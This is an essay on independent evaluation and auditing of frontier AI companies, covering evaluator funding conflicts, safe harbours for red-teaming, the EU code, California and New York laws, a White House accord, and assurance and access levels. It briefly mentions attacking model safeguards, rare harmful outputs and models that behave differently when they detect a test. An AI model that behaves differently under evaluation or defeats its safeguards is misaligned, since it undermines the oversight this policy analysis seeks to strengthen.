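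SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety practices, is mainly funded by Tallinn, who has a stake in Anthropic, and is advised by an Anthropic researcher. It consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has also lowered the company's score from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. A donor's stake evidently doesn't prevent criticism, though outsiders can't tell whether SaferAI would have ranked another company first with a different main funder.

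Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the organization is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He argued that groups like Redwood wouldn't exist without philanthropy, since government institutes struggle to keep staff and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Coefficient has also said publicly that AI safety needs more funders. Moskovitz told the Times that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, which suggests he isn't trying to raise Anthropic's share price.

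These replies are reasonable evidence of good intentions. Critics who compare evaluators with financial auditors want more, because auditors have to avoid certain conflicts whether or not they affect the result. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks that by this standard METR's staff would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic, mainly because of social ties that METR itself discloses, including an office it shares with some AI company staff. Changing METR's funding would not remove these ties.

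In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum and the foundations that fund many of them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he objects that the forum's standard for independent evaluations lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Each measurer could meet this objection with little effort by publishing the amount of every large donation and asking large donors whether they hold shares in the companies it assesses.

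### Other ways to pay

Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. If five companies each contributed $10 million, the resulting $50 million would pay for more than 100 people at AVERI's planned cost per person. By comparison, METR had the equivalent of two and a half people for its eleven weeks at Anthropic.

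Such a fund would stop a company from hiring a friendly evaluator or threatening to drop a critical one. Evaluators would instead have to please whoever ran the fund. They might hesitate to publish findings that hurt every contributor, such as evidence that no company could control its most capable models. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the fund be run by an independent nonprofit in which industry and civil society both have a say. They also want evaluators to rotate between companies after a set period. Rotation would be hard at first because few organisations can do this work, and each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

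As long as contributions are voluntary, a company could also leave the fund after a bad report. A compulsory levy would prevent that. A mandatory fee on companies with publicly traded shares provides most of the funding for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to oversee financial auditors. Brundage would like something similar for AI. The evaluators would then depend on legislators to keep the levy and on officials to spend it fairly, and AI companies could lobby both.

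Auditing also shows the limits of changing who pays. The American fee funds the body that oversees auditors, and companies still pay their own auditors. The system works as well as it does partly because the law requires those companies to be audited, so they can dismiss an auditor but can't go without one. An AI evaluator with fully independent funding could still lack access to the models.

Government grants would free measurers from relying on companies and wealthy donors, and METR already gets some of its money from public bodies. But a government that wants its own AI companies to win may not welcome bad news about them, and a new administration can cancel a programme. Public money also isn't always separate from private money. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that a $10.9 million AI safety programme at the US National Science Foundation was a partnership with Open Philanthropy.

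A cap on how much any one donor may give could ruin an organisation financially, though it would be the simplest rule to write. If Epoch had refused to let Coefficient supply more than half of its listed donations, it would have had to raise another $45.6 million elsewhere or turn down that amount from Coefficient, which would have cut its total from $50 million to about $4.4 million. A cap would also miss cases where several pooled funds get their money from the same people. It makes more sense as a goal for an organisation like AVERI, which started with several donors, than as a condition for Epoch.

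The nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares could do more than any of these rules to address that conflict by gradually selling the shares and buying a broad mix of other investments. The money for its grants would still have come from Anthropic's success, but it would no longer depend on how the company performs from then on.

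## Laws, standards and proposals on access and independence

An evaluator with secure funding still needs AI companies' permission for much of its work, sometimes even to test a product that anyone can buy.

### Testing without permission

Companies' terms of service commonly forbid customers from getting around safety filters, reverse-engineering a model or using it to produce harmful material. Researchers who test models for dangerous capabilities often have to do these things. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone evade the checks on DNA orders, a researcher has to ask it for that help, and the company may not be able to tell the researcher from a criminal. The company can suspend the account, which may end the study, and in principle it can sue.

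In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts for such work. Because a company has an interest in deciding that an embarrassing study was done in bad faith, the proposal would let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

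Companies have adopted the legal half of the proposal more readily than the technical half. OpenAI already protected people who looked for ordinary security flaws, and after seeing an early draft of the proposal it extended that protection to some research on model vulnerabilities and safety. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further: signatories promise not to take legal action against outside evaluators they give access to after a model's release, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this promise, and Meta refused to sign.

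That promise does not help a student with an ordinary account. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still asking policymakers and developers for safe harbours. They want to protect only people who follow established best practices, and to avoid leaving nobody liable when a test causes harm.

### What the EU's code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that could pose systemic risk. The requirement to bring in outside evaluators comes from the code of practice, not the Act itself. Georgetown University's CSET describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign the code still has to obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

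Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator but can't appoint one.

Both exceptions could be large. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, whether a model counts as similarly safe depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. Two models with the same scores can still behave differently when someone attacks their safeguards or when they detect signs of a test. The other exception depends on how hard the company looks for a qualified tester and what terms it offers. A company that offered four days of testing and no right to publish might well find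 no qualified tester willing to accept.

The first draft of the code was shorter and stricter. It would have committed signatories to ensuring "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the EU's AI Office and suitable third parties, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. The final version has exceptions but gives much more detail on what evaluators should get.

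The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that signatories must describe any external evaluations in a safety report before release. They send this report to the AI Office, so the regulator may learn things the public doesn't. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so outsiders can get access without relying on the company's goodwill.

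### American law and the White House Accord

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to disclose their use of outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. A large developer, which according to the law firm ZwillGen means one with annual revenue over $500 million, must publish a framework that includes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved, though it could comply by stating that none were.

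Developers may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a large developer voluntarily promises in its framework that outsiders will test every major model, it becomes legally bound to keep that promise, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

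In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a version of SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers were complying with their own safety protocols. The requirement would not have started until 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, and the final law does not include it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without required independent verification, California may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the expert report written for California's governor, which called transparency alone "insufficient" and said independent verification was necessary. The group campaigns for stronger regulation, but its argument is sound, because California can punish a company for breaking its own framework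 only if somebody finds out. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, who can report breaches they happen to see, but it doesn't assign anyone to look for them.

Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act relies mainly on published frameworks and reports, so it doesn't fill this gap. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to the California law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

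At the federal level, the main text on outside evaluation is a pledge. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, the companies committed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment
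- an internal team that checks these controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

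Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". If a company intends to monitor 10% of what its AI agents do and does so, an auditor could report that the control is operating as intended without asking whether 10% is enough.

In December the signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. An auditor may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for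 the auditors to finish.

The Accord also does not define an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that left out the major risks. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation, but the criticism is still right because the four layers would not rule out either arrangement.

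| Text | Must outsiders assess the company? | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Yes, with two exceptions | Voluntary to sign, but a way to comply with binding law |
| California's SB 53 | No, but large developers must disclose how far they were involved | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, it relies on published frameworks and reports | Binding from January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Yes, without defining who qualifies | Voluntary |

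The federal government also vets some models before release under a voluntary framework. Forlini (2026) reported in August, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Outside evaluators therefore can't design tests to complement the government's, and the public can't tell which tests a model has passed.

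In June 2026 OpenAI made a firmer proposal, calling for compulsory federal evaluations of the most capable models before release, though regulators would not decide whether a company could release them, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law also includes third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint presents its obligations as a list, although the audits and other important requirements depend on earlier steps that OpenAI didn't spell out. If Congress required audits, somebody would have to decide what auditors should check and who qualifies as one before the audits could begin.

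### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues offer the most developed proposal, in a paper on frontier AI auditing led by Brundage's institute, AVERI. The paper defines an audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. It also requires auditors to have deep and secure access to non-public information, so even a good test of a public chatbot doesn't count as an audit.

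An audit should examine the company as a whole and cover misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social harms such as addiction. A model that behaves well in a test may still be dangerous because the company stores its weights carelessly or gives it too much freedom internally.

To tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

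| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company tells them | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | The near-term goal for the leading companies |
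| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, taking fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving them about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

Auditors should get more access at higher levels. This can include a model's internals, the training process, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance documents and interviews with staff. The company might show the most sensitive items to only a few members of the audit team, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

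Even a long audit can be out of date within days if the company changes its model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions no longer apply. Auditors would review slow-changing things such as governance at intervals, return after a major release or a serious incident, and monitor fast-changing things automatically.

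SecureBio's autumn 2026 test of GPT-6.2 Astra belongs at AAL-1. SecureBio had more access than any customer, but it tested only one system for one kind of risk. It depended on OpenAI for the model and the corrected version, and it could not have judged how OpenAI manages biological risk in general. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came closer to AAL-2 because METR interviewed staff and studied the company's research as a whole, although it relied mainly on Anthropic's own measurements.

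AAL-4, the top of the scale, is useful even though nobody can reach it. If only AAL-4 can rule out serious deception, every existing assessment depends on the company being honest to some degree. METR has acknowledged this about its own reviews, but people who read a phrase such as "independently audited" in an advertisement would not know it.

### How much access is "appropriate"?

The EU's code promises evaluators appropriate access, information and time, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues tried to define each phrase for tests of dangerous abilities.

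| Access level | Access and information | Phrase in the code | When it might be enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | Best practice | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | State of the art | A significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | More innovative | A step change, or a release that depends on the test results |

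The Commission may not share their reading, which oddly counts the least access of the three as "best practice". A company that lets evaluators do no more than query a model could cite the table in its defence, although Charnock and colleagues would accept that only for models that pose little new risk.

They argue that more access reduces both kinds of error, one of which is missing a danger. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the answer is short, an evaluator who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word may detect the danger without waiting for the model to give that answer. Evaluators can also attack the model's safeguards more effectively when they can see its internal activity,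 and reading the company's own test results can show them what its staff forgot to test.

More time can also help prevent the other error, the false alarm. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly indicating danger. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If the evaluator has time to repeat every alarming test and counts only those that indicate danger twice, the chance falls to about 5%. Companies have a commercial interest in avoiding false alarms, so they too stand to gain from giving testers more time.

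More access also creates security risks. Someone who can train the model further or study its safety classifiers learns how to defeat them. Word probabilities that help an evaluator can also help a competitor work out the model's size and design. A dishonest evaluator could plan a cyberattack with a version that refuses nothing. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

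Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries: accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, and document rooms on the company's premises. Evaluators can also work with some of a model's internals through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. Other tools are less mature. Secure enclaves, for example, let people run tests on data they can't see, but they still require all parties to be online at once. These measures all take up company staff time, and small evaluators may find them just as burdensome.

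This is fairly convincing about the theft of weights and documents, but less so about know-how, because evaluators will remember how a rival trains its models after their accounts expire. To protect know-how, companies have to rely on confidentiality agreements and on evaluators they trust, which gives them a respectable reason to keep choosing the same few.

### What companies and evaluators ask of themselves

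The companies' own position leaves more to their discretion. A Frontier Model Forum report describes outside assessments that developers arrange "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to be informative, and the developer decides when that is. The report describes what member companies do or are considering, and sets no standards.

It divides the work into three functions. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own tests, for instance by repeating those with results close to a danger threshold. In robustness, they use methods they choose themselves. In supplementation, they add expertise or staff that the company lacks. Supplementation is useful, but it isn't independent scrutiny, because the outsiders are helping to produce the company's assessment. A firm that did this work and later confirmed the results would be in the position Desai warns about.

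The Forum acknowledges that few organisations can carry out outside review rigorously and securely, and that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. Replication often finds real faults, such as mistakes in the original test or a model that is surprisingly sensitive to small changes in wording. The Forum also concedes that reviewing documents alone can miss how safeguards work under stress. These are good reasons to give evaluators more access, but the Forum does not recommend a minimum.

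The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations in its standard, AEF-1. According to Charnock and colleagues, one condition is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access required therefore depends on the claim being tested. Showing that a model refuses dangerous requests may require only prompting it, while showing that it has no hidden behaviours requires far more access. AEF-1 doesn't list what access is sufficient for each claim, so an evaluator and a company can still disagree about every case.

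A shared standard helps evaluators even if it is vague, because an evaluator negotiating alone can lose the job to a less demanding competitor. If every serious evaluator asks for the same terms, a company that refuses them has fewer evaluators to choose from. The standard has no force beyond that, and it doesn't cover every conflict of interest, as Bak-Coleman's complaint about donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies shows.

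Voluntary testing can still become normal when customers care about the results. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* gives the example of Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily. The comparison works well for released chatbots but not for models that a company uses only internally, because customers aren't deciding whether to buy them and testers can't buy them either.

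### Would compulsory audits be worth having?

The main objection to compulsory audits is that they would reassure people without making anyone safer. Auditors might work through a checklist that was already out of date when the law passed, or go easy on the companies that pay them. Cotra's point about the lack of settled methods adds to the worry, because auditors would still issue certificates if a law required them.

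Brundage and colleagues list box-ticking among the most urgent problems. They want auditors to choose their own measures and change the scope when something unexpected comes up. To prevent capture, they propose standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before anyone moves between an auditor and a company. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", similar to the American board that oversees financial auditors. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke bad auditors' accreditation.

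These remedies partly work against each other. A detailed checklist makes a lenient auditor easy to catch, because anyone can see which steps the auditor skipped, but it also encourages box-ticking. Giving auditors discretion reduces box-ticking but makes leniency harder to prove. Financial auditing can favour detailed rules because accountants broadly agree on what a correct set of accounts looks like, but AI evaluators don't yet agree on what a safe company looks like.

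AI auditors would also have very few clients. A large accounting firm can lose one client with little effect, but an AI auditor that worked equally for all six signatories of the Accord would lose a sixth of its income if one left. Pooled funds would help, as would a rule that a company can't dismiss its auditor during an assessment. The overseeing board would have trouble too, because it would be hiring from the same small group of experts as the auditors and the companies.

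But the objection applies at least as strongly to voluntary audits. A company that arranges its own audit can pick the auditor, narrow the scope and decline to renew the contract, as the Accord allows. Capture is therefore a poor reason to leave the choice to the companies, though it does call for carefully written rules.

The lack of settled methods is a better argument, but mainly against requiring a pass or fail verdict. A law could instead require the largest developers to admit a qualified evaluator, answer its questions, and let it publish its conclusions and say what the company withheld. Evaluators would then be free to improve their methods and to report that they couldn't reach a conclusion. Governments could achieve part of this without a new law by making audits a condition of public contracts, with stricter terms for systems used in defence and health, as Brundage and colleagues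 suggest.

The shortage of auditors remains a problem, which California's committee meant to solve by waiting until 2030. A fixed date gives people a reason to train as auditors and investors a reason to pay for the training, whereas a voluntary market may stay small because nobody can count on the demand. But four and a half years was too long to wait. In the 16 months after the committee proposed it, the longest time horizon that METR had measured grew more than tenfold. A duty that started sooner, with the few largest companies and the few evaluators already able to examine them, would better fit the pace of the technology.
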